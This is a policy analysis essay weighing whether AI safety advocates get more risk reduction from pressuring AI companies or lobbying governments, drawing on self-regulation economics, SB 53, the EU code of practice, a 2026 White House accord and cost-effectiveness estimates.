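*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models how companies forestall regulation as a three-stage game. Companies first decide how far to restrain themselves. The people who would benefit from regulation then decide whether to organise. If they do, both sides lobby and the government sets a rule. Because companies move first, they can promise just enough restraint to make organising not worth the trouble.

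A simplified version shows how much is enough. Let *L* be what a law would be worth to campaigners, *x* what the companies' promise is worth to them, *F* the cost of a campaign and *q* its chance of success. A campaign is worthwhile only if

q × (L − x) > F

so companies can prevent it by making a promise worth

x = L − F/q

Suppose, with invented figures, that the law would be worth $100 million to campaigners, and that a campaign would cost $30 million and have a 50% chance of success. Companies would then need to promise something worth $40 million to prevent the campaign. The campaigners are better off accepting, because they could expect only $20 million from campaigning (0.5 × $100 million − $30 million). The companies avoid a stricter law and the cost of fighting it. Maxwell and colleagues show that under certain conditions such a bargain leaves nobody worse off.

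The bargain fails if the companies don't keep their promise. Campaigners who trust a $40 million promise and receive less than half of it would have done better to fight for the law. This is a serious risk with AI companies because they have published little evidence about some of their 2023 commitments.

A promise can also leave people outside the campaign worse off. Suppose the law would be worth another $400 million to the rest of the public, so a 50% chance of it was worth $200 million to them. If the promise gives them 40% of the law's value, or $160 million, they lose $40 million, which is more than the $20 million the campaigners gain. An AI catastrophe would affect almost everyone, but few people campaign about it, so the public's loss could be much larger than the campaigners' gain.

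In *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, Egorov and Harstad (2017) studied a version of the game that runs over time and found that self-regulation saves administrative costs but causes delay. Delay may be tolerable when the danger is stable, but a promise designed for this year's AI models could hold off a law until the models are much more dangerous.

### Do promises reduce support for regulation?

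Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, ran experiments to test whether companies can forestall regulation by voluntarily limiting their environmental damage. The participants were voters, government officials, and activists reached with the help of the Audubon Society, a bird conservation group. Relatively modest voluntary programmes discouraged all three groups from seeking much stricter regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry took part.

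The result for activists is the most worrying, because they supply the pressure for new laws. If modest promises satisfy even them, companies may not have to promise much. But an experiment leaves out the watchdogs who point out what is missing from a real promise. People may also trust AI companies' promises less than promises about pollution. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 74% of Americans said they did not trust the leaders of AI companies.

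Other experiments suggest that company promises can help legislation. *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* (2019) reports two studies of how people respond when companies adopt politically contested practices, such as sustainable forestry or cage-free eggs. Announcing the change could increase support for a law requiring it, perhaps because the announcement persuaded people that there was a problem. The effect varied with people's politics.

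These findings are compatible if the effect of an announcement depends on its content. Dario Amodei's September essay described a danger that companies could not handle alone, which should make people want a law. The White House accord described layers of oversight that companies would set up themselves, which might reassure people. A pollster could test this by showing each text to a random half of a sample and asking everyone about the same bill.

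### From company policy to law

In October 2023, only three months after companies made their commitments, President Biden made part of them binding. His executive order required developers to report how they had red-teamed their largest models and how they protected model weights. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but its threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations remained in use because California's legislators had adopted it in SB 1047 and then did so again in SB 53.

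Frontier safety frameworks took two years to become law. METR, then a project of the Alignment Research Center, developed the idea, and Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed, and then sixteen companies made the same promise at the Seoul summit. In 2024 Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* reported that several people valued voluntary commitments partly because they let policymakers see prototypes of possible rules. Chris Painter of METR told Transformer that "external assessments with teeth" would eventually be necessary.

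The EU published its code of practice in July 2025, and California adopted SB 53 two months later. Both require a framework, but they treat the strongest parts of the Seoul promise differently.

| Subject | Seoul promise (2024) | SB 53 | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | Set thresholds for intolerable risk | Describe how the company sets and assesses thresholds for catastrophic risk | Define levels of risk and justify them |
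| Risk above the limit | Don't develop or deploy the model | No duty to stop | Proceed only if the risk is acceptable under the company's own criteria |
| Outside assessment | Consider it "as appropriate" | Describe how the company uses it | Obtain it, with some exceptions |
| Changes to the framework | No set procedure | Publish material changes and the reasons within 30 days | Review the framework at least yearly and send updates to the EU's AI Office |

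California's SB 53 made safety frameworks compulsory but left out the promise not to build a model that is too dangerous. So when Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause months later, in February 2026, the law required a published justification for such a change but did not prohibit it. The European code kept more of the original promise, but signing it is voluntary.

Company policies therefore seem to have made these laws easier to pass but limited what they required. When critics complained that frameworks were impractical, legislators could point out that the leading developers already had them. They couldn't say the same of requirements that few companies had tried. Campaigners who want a strong law later therefore have a reason to get one developer to adopt a strong practice now, even if its rivals refuse.

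Company promises don't always become law, though. In November 2024 Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said the government would legislate within a year to make developers' voluntary testing agreements binding. In February 2026 PauseAI was still criticising the government for passing no new law.

Companies also sometimes offer a promise as a substitute for a law. In August 2025, OpenAI asked California's governor to treat developers as complying with state requirements if they had signed the EU code or a safety agreement with a US federal agency. California's SB 53 contains no such general exemption. If the governor had agreed, a commitment that OpenAI could withdraw from would have replaced a legal duty.

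### Why would a company want its rivals bound?

A company that already pays for a safeguard has a financial reason to support a law requiring it. In an invented example, a developer spends $200 million a year on safeguards and loses another $300 million in profit to rivals that have none. If a law required every developer to have them, its spending would stay the same and it would recover the $300 million, whether or not the safeguards were useful.

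A company can do more than the rules require in order to bring about stricter ones. In a 2008 model by the economist Vincenzo Denicolò, a company with low compliance costs voluntarily adopts a cleaner technology, which persuades the government that a strict standard is affordable. The standard then hurts the company's less efficient competitor. Anthropic might gain in the same way if its voluntary safeguards persuaded legislators that every developer could afford them.

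The content of a proposed rule is better evidence of whether a company is trying to capture its regulators than the company's motive, which can't show this because useful and useless laws can both be profitable. An audit costing $20 million a year would be less than 0.1% of OpenAI's annual revenue at its second-quarter 2026 rate, but 20% of the revenue of a start-up earning $100 million. If the start-up's models are much less dangerous, making it pay for the same audit mainly protects OpenAI. SB 53 largely avoids this problem because its main duties apply only to developers with large revenues.

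It also matters who would enforce the rule and whether it could hurt its supporters. A company trying to capture regulation would prefer standards its own staff write and a body it helps fund. Anthropic's policy chief instead called for a power to block unsafe models, which officials could use against Anthropic, as they had used export controls in June. This counts against the capture explanation but doesn't refute it, because the leading company might still expect to do better than its rivals under such a system.

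Advocates should also worry about the opposite kind of capture, in which a company lobbies for bad rules and then does better than they require. De Bettignies and Robinson argue that this can benefit the company, because employees who want to do good place a value on working there and the company gains part of that value. Many researchers join AI developers because they care about safety, so a developer with a careful reputation might lose some of its appeal to them if the law made every competitor equally careful. Advocates can test for this by asking the company to support a requirement stricter than its current practice, since a law that only copies its existing policy would require almost no change from it.

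### What happened in September 2026?

In September 2026 several AI companies asked for rules, and the White House responded with a voluntary accord. Senator Mark Warner's bill failed on the day the companies signed. The bipartisan talks on a safety bill were in trouble well before the accord, though the timing makes it look as if the accord forestalled legislation.

On 10 September a bipartisan Senate bill seemed to be gaining support, and *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce it the following week. By the next day they were disagreeing about how far it should go, according to *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026). Amodei's essay did not appear until 12 September, so it caused neither the support nor the disagreement. Two other senators, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, were pressing congressional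 leaders to hold a vote on their own bill on 15 September, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

The bipartisan talks had stalled by 4.43 a.m. on 29 September, when Everett and Gold published their report. Ted Cruz blocked Warner's separate bill later that day, before the White House released the text of the accord. The companies and the White House must have negotiated the text earlier, so Cruz may have already known about the accord. But none of the objections that Roll Call reported mentioned it.

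House Speaker Mike Johnson's remarks are better evidence that company promises forestall legislation. After lunch with the executives, he did not commit to any legislation and praised the industry's "statement of principles" for its internal and external review. But Johnson had said earlier that month that companies could police themselves, so the accord may have given him a better argument for a position he already held.

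Other legislators treated voluntary measures as a step towards law. Thom Tillis, a Republican, wanted to bring the industry together to work out which rules it could impose on itself, and suggested that this might lead to some kind of certification. Andy Kim, a Democrat, mentioned the steps companies had taken when arguing for Warner's bill. The same day, Hawley published an article calling for mandatory testing. The signatories wrote in the accord that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps", but named no date or bill.

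Several kinds of evidence could show that the accord weakened the legislation:

- A legislator who wanted a vote in mid-September later cites the accord as a reason to wait.
- Later drafts of a bill leave out audits or testing because the accord covers them.
- Messages show that companies or White House officials used the accord to persuade legislators to delay.

No evidence of this kind has become public. The accord also did not end interest in a law. Belmore reported on 1 October that Warner would keep pushing the bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act. In early December, Democrats were still pursuing measures against AI's worst harms, according to the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). The Quinnipiac poll also found that 91% of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI, although a single poll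 can't show whether the accord changed anyone's mind.

The accord also could not have done much harm in autumn 2026, because a federal safety law was already unlikely to pass. If the law had a 5% chance, the accord could have lowered it by at most five percentage points. The next Congress will be more favourable, so the accord could do much more damage in 2027. If a bill then has a 50% chance, the accord could reduce it far more by persuading a few wavering senators to wait.

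### How the threat of a law affects promises

Companies should promise more when a law looks more likely. In the simplified model above, a campaign with a 30% chance of success isn't worth running, so companies promise nothing. At 50% they offer $40 million, and at 75% they offer $60 million. At a 50% chance, cutting the campaign's cost from $30 million to $15 million raises the necessary promise from $40 million to $70 million. Drafting a bill and recruiting sponsors in advance can therefore improve what companies offer, even if the bill never passes.

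Maxwell and colleagues also found this effect in data on American toxic emissions. They measured the threat of regulation by membership of conservation groups, and found that a greater threat led companies to reduce their toxic releases. The measure is imperfect, because places with many conservationists may also have neighbours who complain and customers who prefer cleaner companies. But DuPont's managers acted similarly in 1986, when they endorsed limits on CFCs partly because they expected strict American rules.

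AI companies have also tended to promise more when the threat of regulation was greater. Anthropic cited a political climate hostile to regulation as one reason for weakening its safety policy in February 2026. That September, with Congress alarmed and elections approaching, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit evaluators. Safety incidents also became much more serious between those dates, so the threat of a law doesn't fully explain the change.

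### Which should advocates press first?

When a law has little chance of passing, as in Washington for most of 2025 and 2026, advocates lose little by seeking promises from companies first. They can make a later law easier by asking for measures that a legislator could copy, such as a fixed timetable for publishing test results. They should also ask that each promise last until a binding rule replaces it, as the companies agreed in 2023.

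Once a law has a real chance of passing, advocates should be reluctant to give up their campaign for it in return for a company's promise. American egg campaigners dropped their ballot measures in 2011 in exchange for a deal on a national law, but Congress never passed the law. AI safety groups would also struggle to keep their side of such a deal, because if ControlAI agreed to stop lobbying, Encode and PauseAI could carry on.

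Campaigns against companies can still be useful at that stage, but for a different purpose. Egorov and Harstad find that when there is no active regulator, activists continue a boycott to make self-regulation more likely. When there is one, companies regulate themselves to prevent public rules, and activists continue the boycott to make those rules more likely. A campaign against a developer during a debate in Congress could therefore aim mainly to show legislators what the company is still doing, whether or not it makes a new promise.

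Advocates who want a law also face an awkward choice about how many companies to sign up. A promise that covers the whole industry solves the problem of competition, but according to experiments by Malhotra and colleagues, it is also the kind most likely to make a law seem unnecessary. If only one or two developers make a demanding promise, advocates can cite the others as a reason for legislation, and the developers that promised have a reason to want their rivals bound by the same requirements.

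The accord's six signatories fall between these cases, because they include most of the leading American developers but have promised only modest measures. When Congress returns in January, advocates could ask each of them to support a bill that makes the accord's outside audits mandatory, with independent auditors and published findings. If any company refused, legislators would have good reason to stop treating the accord as a substitute for the bill.

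## Which target yields more risk reduction for the same effort?

Neither companies nor governments are always the better target. With plausible figures, a company campaign and a lobbying campaign of the same size reduce risk by similar amounts, and slightly different odds of getting the government to act would change which one reduces it more. Published estimates don't settle the question because they cover elections and lobbying but not campaigns against AI developers.

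### A worked comparison

The five yardsticks can be multiplied together:

expected risk reduction = p × c × k × d × R

Here *p* is how much the campaign raises the chance that its target adopts the measure, *c* is the share of frontier development the measure covers, and *k* is the share of the measure's requirements that developers carry out. *d* is the share of the dangerous period when the measure is in force. *R* is the risk the measure would remove if every developer obeyed it throughout that period.

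Suppose two campaigns cost the same and make the same demand, but one targets a large developer and the other a legislature. All figures are illustrative.

| | Company campaign | Campaign for a law |
|---|---|---|
| Added chance of success (*p*) | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Coverage (*c*) | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Compliance (*k*) | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Duration (*d*) | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Product | 0.006 | 0.0045 |

The company campaign removes 0.6% of *R* on average, and the campaign for a law removes about 0.45%. The company campaign removes more only because it is ten times as likely to succeed. If passed, the law would remove 44.8% of *R* (0.7 × 0.8 × 0.8), about 7.5 times the 6% that the company's promise would remove.

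The law becomes the better target once lobbying raises its chance of passing by more than about 1.3 percentage points (0.006 ÷ 0.448). Nobody can estimate the effect of lobbying precisely enough to distinguish 1 point from 1.3. The comparison is just as sensitive to the other figures. If the company kept its promise for 30% of the dangerous period instead of 40%, the two campaigns would reduce risk by almost the same amount.

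Multiplying also assumes that covering 30% of development removes 30% of the risk. This is reasonable for a safeguard against model theft, since each protected model is one fewer to steal. But it overestimates the benefit of a delay, because if one developer slows down and the others don't, the first dangerous model may arrive just as soon. A single company's promise to slow down could therefore reduce the risk by close to zero.

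#### When the demands differ

Suppose instead that the company campaign asks for a published safety report, which would reduce risk by 0.1 percentage points if everyone complied, while the bill would let officials block unsafe models, which would reduce risk by 1 percentage point. With the other figures unchanged, the bill is about 7.5 times as valuable as the company campaign.

But a stronger bill is usually harder to pass. If asking for the power to block models cut the added chance of success from 1% to 0.1%, the company campaign would be slightly ahead again. A more ambitious demand is worth making only if its greater value more than makes up for its lower chance of success. Campaigners who compare a modest promise with an ideal law without lowering the law's odds will always prefer the law.

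#### When one win affects the other

A company's promise can make a law more likely by showing that a safeguard is practical, or less likely by forestalling it. If winning the promise raised the law's chance by four percentage points, the value of the company campaign would rise from 0.006 to 0.0078. If it lowered the law's chance by about 13 points, that would cancel the promise's value, but the chance can fall that far only if it was at least 13% to begin with.

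Lobbying for a bill could also frighten companies into making the same promise. If it raised the chance of that by three percentage points, it would add 0.0018 to the lobbying campaign's value, bringing its total to about 0.0063, just above the company campaign's. These sums slightly overstate the combined value because they count some of the benefit twice when a law covers a company that had already promised.

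### What do the published estimates say?

#### Electing one legislator

The most detailed public estimate concerns Alex Bores's campaign for Congress. Neyman (2025), in *Consider donating to Alex Bores, author of the RAISE Act*, calculated that $85,000 given on the day Bores announced would raise the chance of winning by one percentage point. The steps were:

1. Bores had a 1.6% chance of losing the primary by fewer than 1,000 votes.
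2. Campaign advertising would win one more vote for each $300, so $300,000 would win 1,000 votes and add about 1.6 points to the chance of victory. That comes to $190,000 a point.
3. Money given on the first day was worth 2.5 times as much, because a strong start attracts endorsements.
4. Donations might provoke spending by the industry's super PAC, so their value fell by about 10%.

Neyman then estimated how much a victory for Bores would reduce the risk of an existential catastrophe. The estimate assumed that the difference between wise and unwise decisions by the US government would change that risk by 5%, that Congress accounted for 10% of those decisions, and that Bores would make Congress 2% better on AI. Doubling the result, to allow for higher offices Bores might hold later, gives a reduction in risk of 1 in 5,000.

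A commenter on Neyman's post calculated that this costs $4 million to $5 million per basis point (a hundredth of a percentage point) of risk reduction. The commenter had seen $100 million per basis point used as the standard for a good bet. In a later note, Neyman rated donations to Bores in December 2025 as about 25 times better than donations to standard AI safety charities.

Dickens (2025), in *Epistemic Spot Check*, rebuilt the election half of the calculation and found it reasonable, but was less certain of the result than Neyman had been. Neyman's 50% confidence interval for the cost of one percentage point was $40,000 to $170,000, and Dickens's was $36,000 to $380,000. The biggest uncertainty was the cost of a vote. Dickens also pointed out that it is harder to estimate how a legislator changes the law and how the law changes the risk, which the rebuilt model left out.

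That half of the estimate now looks too generous. Neyman thought Bores might be the only member of Congress to make AI safety a priority, but a year later members of both parties were competing to sponsor safety bills. An equal share of influence among the 435 House members is 0.23%, not 2%. At 0.23%, the cost rises to about $37 million per basis point, which still meets the commenter's standard. Micah Lasher, who beat Bores, had also campaigned on AI safety, so electing Bores instead would have changed less than Neyman assumed.

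The race also became far more expensive. Neyman had allowed for about $2 million in spending by the industry's super PAC if it seriously entered the race. By mid-June it had spent more than three times that, according to *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026). In *Update on the Alex Bores campaign*, Neyman estimated that $3,500 would now win about five votes, or $700 a vote, and add a little over 0.01 percentage points to the chance of victory. Each percentage point therefore cost about four times as much as on the first day.

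The estimate gave Bores only a 20% chance of winning, so his defeat doesn't refute it. Neyman hoped that a win would encourage other legislators to stand up to the industry, and some of that benefit may have survived the loss. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) found no sign that the loss would lead future candidates to avoid AI safety.

#### Banning superintelligence

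ControlAI's estimate for lobbying is much bolder. In *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI* (2026), it put the chance of an international ban on artificial superintelligence within a few years at about 10% if it had $50 million a year, and about 30% with $500 million. Two of its staff had independently guessed similar numbers. According to a footnote, the probabilities came mostly from gut feeling.

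Commenters objected that the post gave no reason why the larger budget would yield 30% rather than 3% or 0.3%. One of the staff replied that public opinion is too chaotic for a formal model, so any estimate would rest on guesses. That is a fair reason to guess, but two colleagues with the same employer and plan are likely to make the same errors.

The cost-effectiveness of a campaign for a ban depends heavily on the guessed chance of success. Suppose a ban would remove five percentage points of risk and the campaign needed $50 million a year for three years. With a 10% chance of success, the campaign would cost $3 million per basis point of expected risk reduction, even better than Neyman's figure for Bores. With a 0.3% chance, it would cost $100 million per basis point and only just count as a good bet.

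Some critics thought the campaign could do harm, which an estimate made by multiplying positive numbers cannot show. One argued that warnings about AI had led people to found OpenAI and Anthropic, and that politicians who learned how powerful AI might become would race to control it. ControlAI answered that entrepreneurs act alone, while democratic governments spread decisions among many people, and that this favours caution. Another commenter mentioned the creation of nuclear weapons, which is some evidence against ControlAI's answer.

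#### Company campaigns

Nobody appears to have published a comparable estimate for a campaign against an AI developer, but we can ask how much such a campaign would have to achieve.

Suppose an AI campaign costs $4 million, about what the Rainforest Action Network budgets for one of its campaigns, and removes 0.6% of *R*, as in the worked comparison. To match Neyman's original figure for Bores, the campaign's demand would have to remove about 1.6 percentage points of risk when fully adopted. To match the less generous figure of $37 million per basis point, it would have to remove only 0.18 points. A timetable for publishing test results would probably remove less than either amount, but reliable containment of AI agents during training might reach the lower one.

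#### How much is worth spending?

Economists can estimate how much a society should spend to reduce the risk, but this doesn't show whether advocates should pressure companies or governments. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from what Americans pay to avoid other dangers. At those rates, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 a person, more than a year's output per head. Most versions of Jones's model justify spending at least 1% of GDP a year, roughly $300 billion in the United States, even if they give no weight to future generations, but this depends on how effective the spending is. Both kinds of advocacy together cost a tiny fraction of that, so a donor who could expand the total budget would do more good than one who only moved money between them.

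### What do strategists recommend?

#### Public pressure first

Holly Elmore of PauseAI's American branch argued in 2023 that AI safety had relied too much on insiders. Polls that year found that majorities of Americans supported a pause, but hardly anyone was organising these supporters. Elmore thought "pause AI" was a good message because it is hard to misread in a dangerous way, whereas "regulate AI" could mean almost anything. Protests also draw on people who wouldn't otherwise work on AI safety, so they needn't take researchers away from other work.

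Elmore's best argument is that public pressure helps with both targets. Companies had little reason to agree to a campaign's demands, but would have more if agreeing improved their image with a sceptical public. In the worked comparison, doubling *p* for both campaigns doubles the value of each, so their ranking stays the same.

The main reply is that people can agree with a pollster without acting on it. The marches of 2026 drew a few hundred people, and few people based their vote on AI that November. Elmore also worried that AI safety could become a partisan cause, so that half the country would reject a pause because of who proposed it. That hasn't happened so far, since senators from both parties have written safety bills.

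#### Money for political advocacy now

Jason Green-Lowe, who led a lobbying group called the Center for AI Policy, argued in a 2025 series of posts that American AI governance had its priorities backwards, with about three researchers for every advocate. He argued that developers take excessive risks because they gain more from an early release than they would pay for a disaster, and that more research won't change that. Four technology companies alone had 299 federal lobbyists.

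Green-Lowe also argued that waiting wouldn't help, because opponents will mobilise whenever a serious bill appears and people can only learn to lobby by doing it. The Center's proposals would cost the industry about $1 billion a year. If they gave even a 0.1% chance of preventing a billion deaths, and each life was worth $1 million, the expected benefit would be $1 trillion.

*The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, published in August 2026, makes a similar case. It gives a ratio of 3.6 researchers per advocate and a guess that most of the world's 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic AI risk.

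Readers of Green-Lowe's series replied that advocacy can backfire. Advocates had worked closely with the Biden administration, and its executive order on AI then gave Republicans a reason to oppose AI safety. Green-Lowe agreed that relying on one party had been careless, but saw this as a reason to seek sponsors from both parties.

Lack of awareness may have been the obstacle in 2025, but the failure of the Senate bills in September 2026 suggests that raising awareness is not always enough, since more briefings of sympathetic legislators would not have changed Ted Cruz's mind.

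#### Policies that governments already want

In 2025, when governments had lost interest in AI safety, Jess Whittlestone's *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested* recommended policies that reduce AI risk and also serve aims governments already have. Her examples include using AI to develop vaccines, which would help against engineered diseases, and preparing for AI-assisted cyberattacks on essential services. She also advised advocates to draft stronger rules in the meantime, for when interest returned. She insisted that the shared benefits be real, because disguising a safety policy as something else would damage trust.

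Advocacy is more likely to succeed when it supports an aim the government already has, but some of that chance isn't due to the advocates. A government that wants better cyberdefence, for example, may build it anyway. No existing economic aim is likely to lead a government to slow AI development.

Anton Leicht, in *AI Safety Policy Can’t Go On Like This*, was more pessimistic about rebranding. Leicht argued that safety advocates had succeeded in 2023 because politicians knew little about AI and wanted neutral experts. By 2025, politicians thought they understood AI and knew which side the experts were on. Renaming AI safety "AI security" would fool nobody unless advocates also gave up some of their demands. Leicht wanted advocates to save their political capital and avoid quick wins in state legislatures, since opponents would blame them for every bad clause in a state AI law.

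Leicht's warning that voters support safety rules without giving them priority was still true in November 2026. The advice about state laws looks worse. California and New York passed narrow laws that mostly spared small companies, and there is little sign that either produced the backlash Leicht feared. The laws also gave Congress something to bargain with.

#### Domestic rules before treaties

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had proposed an international slowdown before turning to what the United States could do alone. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, argue that Washington could require American companies to slow down today with little preparation, and set out four ways to do it:

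- Companies temporarily stop improving their models, for instance by spending all their computing power on serving customers.
- Companies spend at least 70% of their computing power on customers and 25% on safety research whose code and results they publish. This leaves at most 5% for everything else.
- Companies may automate AI research only with models that finished training some time ago, perhaps nine months.
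- Independent assessors estimate the risk each company creates, and the government sets a maximum.

The rule on computing power is clever because auditors don't have to decide what counts as safety research. They check that the work is public, and a company gains little by publishing its best ideas for more capable models. The limit on risk is harder to defend. The example limit of 1% existential risk per month would add up to about 11% in a year. Lifland and colleagues consider this approach the best in principle but admit that an incompetent or malicious government could misuse it.

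They also expect American pacing to slow Chinese companies, which would have weaker models to copy and fewer ideas to steal, but nobody knows how much it would slow them. ControlAI prefers to build support in several countries at once, hoping that two or three determined middle powers could start a treaty. A commenter replied that a ban was very unlikely without American leadership. That seems right, since most of the companies a ban would bind are American.

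#### Practical gains inside companies

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy who now works at Anthropic, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research put more weight on what developers can do without a law. Many safeguards, such as monitoring AI agents for signs of sabotage, cost little compared with training a model. A few determined employees may get them adopted even if executives care only moderately about the danger. Karnofsky argues that once one company has made a safeguard cheap and practical, others can copy it and governments can require it. Greenblatt wants plans that would help even without political will.

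This supports working inside companies more than campaigning against them, but outside campaigners can also use it to decide what to ask for. It fits Jamie Harris's view that pressure can change what companies do, as long as campaigners demand little of them.

The strongest reply is that low-effort measures may not be enough. METR's reassurance about Anthropic, for example, rested mainly on the limits of Anthropic's models, not on its safeguards. Employees can also lose the argument, as OpenAI's safety staff apparently did before the attack on Hugging Face. The developers that most need such measures are probably not the ones most open to them.

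### When does each target come out ahead?

The strategists disagree partly because they expect different circumstances. The table changes one part of the worked comparison at a time, again using illustrative figures.

| Situation | Changed figures | Company campaign | Campaign for a law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | None | 0.0060 | 0.0045 |
| The demand is very costly | Chance falls to 0.01 for the company and 0.005 for the law | 0.0006 | 0.0022 |
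| Dangerous models arrive soon | Duration rises to 0.8 for the promise and falls to 0.2 for the law | 0.0120 | 0.0011 |
| Twenty equal developers | The promise covers 0.05 | 0.0010 | 0.0045 |
| A political opening | The law's chance rises to 0.05 | 0.0060 | 0.0224 |

Pressuring companies yields more risk reduction for the same effort when the goal is a cheap technical safeguard, but pressuring governments works better when the goal is costly restraint, such as a delay. Companies will fight a bill that imposes restraint, but legislators who vote for it don't risk losing customers as a company would if it chose to delay.

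Pressuring companies also makes more sense if dangerous models will arrive soon. A law that takes two years to come into force covers 60% of a five-year dangerous period, but only 20% of one that lasts two and a half years. A company's promise can take effect next month, and a shorter period leaves less time for the company to abandon it. This argument applies only to legislatures, though. Officials who already have the necessary powers, as the Commerce Department did in June, may be the fastest target of all.

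Pressuring governments makes more sense when there are many developers, since campaigners would otherwise need to win the same promise from each company. The advantage shrinks if the additional developers are abroad, where a national law may not reach them.

The same lobbying achieves more when there is a political opening. Suppose a bill must pass five stages and advocates can raise its chance at one of them from 70% to 90%. If the bill has a 50% chance at each of the other four stages, this adds only 1.25 percentage points to its chance of becoming law, just below the 1.3 points needed to beat the company campaign. If it has a 90% chance at each of them, the same effort adds about 13 points. Advocates should therefore consider a bill's chances at every stage when judging how much one friendly committee chair would help.

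### Who is doing the pressing, and what are others doing?

The chance of success differs between groups, so the average can mislead. The Midas Project knows how to document broken promises, and former congressional staff know whom to call about an amendment. If either took up the other's work, the loss of skill might outweigh the benefit of a better target. The law also limits what some advocates can do. American charities may do only a little lobbying and may not support candidates, and foreigners can't donate to American campaigns. Americans can donate, but Neyman warned that donations are public and could lose the donor a government job.

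Skills matter less if people can learn them quickly. ControlAI says its lobbyists started with no political connections, and that about one staff member in Washington briefed 18 members of Congress and more than 90 congressional offices in five months. This shows that a newcomer can get meetings, but getting a bill past a hostile chair probably takes the relationships that Green-Lowe thought only practice could build.

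The value of extra work also depends on how much others are already doing. By ControlAI's own guesses, the first $50 million a year gives a 10% chance and the next $450 million adds only 20 percentage points, so each later dollar achieves less than a quarter as much on average. A donor might therefore do more good by starting a neglected kind of campaign than by adding to the best-funded one, even if the latter has achieved more so far.

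Diminishing returns give the movement as a whole a reason to press both targets. Suppose that the results of each kind of campaign grow with the square root of spending, so that four times the money achieves twice as much. If company campaigns reduce risk by 0.006 and lobbying reduces it by 0.0045 for the same budget, the best plan is to give company campaigns about 64% of the money and lobbying 36%. Putting everything into company campaigns would achieve less, because the first dollars spent on lobbying achieve more than the last dollars spent on companies.

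A small group can't usefully split its effort between companies and governments. It would do better to specialise in whichever target the movement is neglecting. Full-time watchdogs of AI developers are still rare, while the two election networks alone have spent tens of millions of dollars. But election advertising is only one way to influence governments, and cheap, unglamorous work such as drafting amendments and finding Republican sponsors may be just as neglected.
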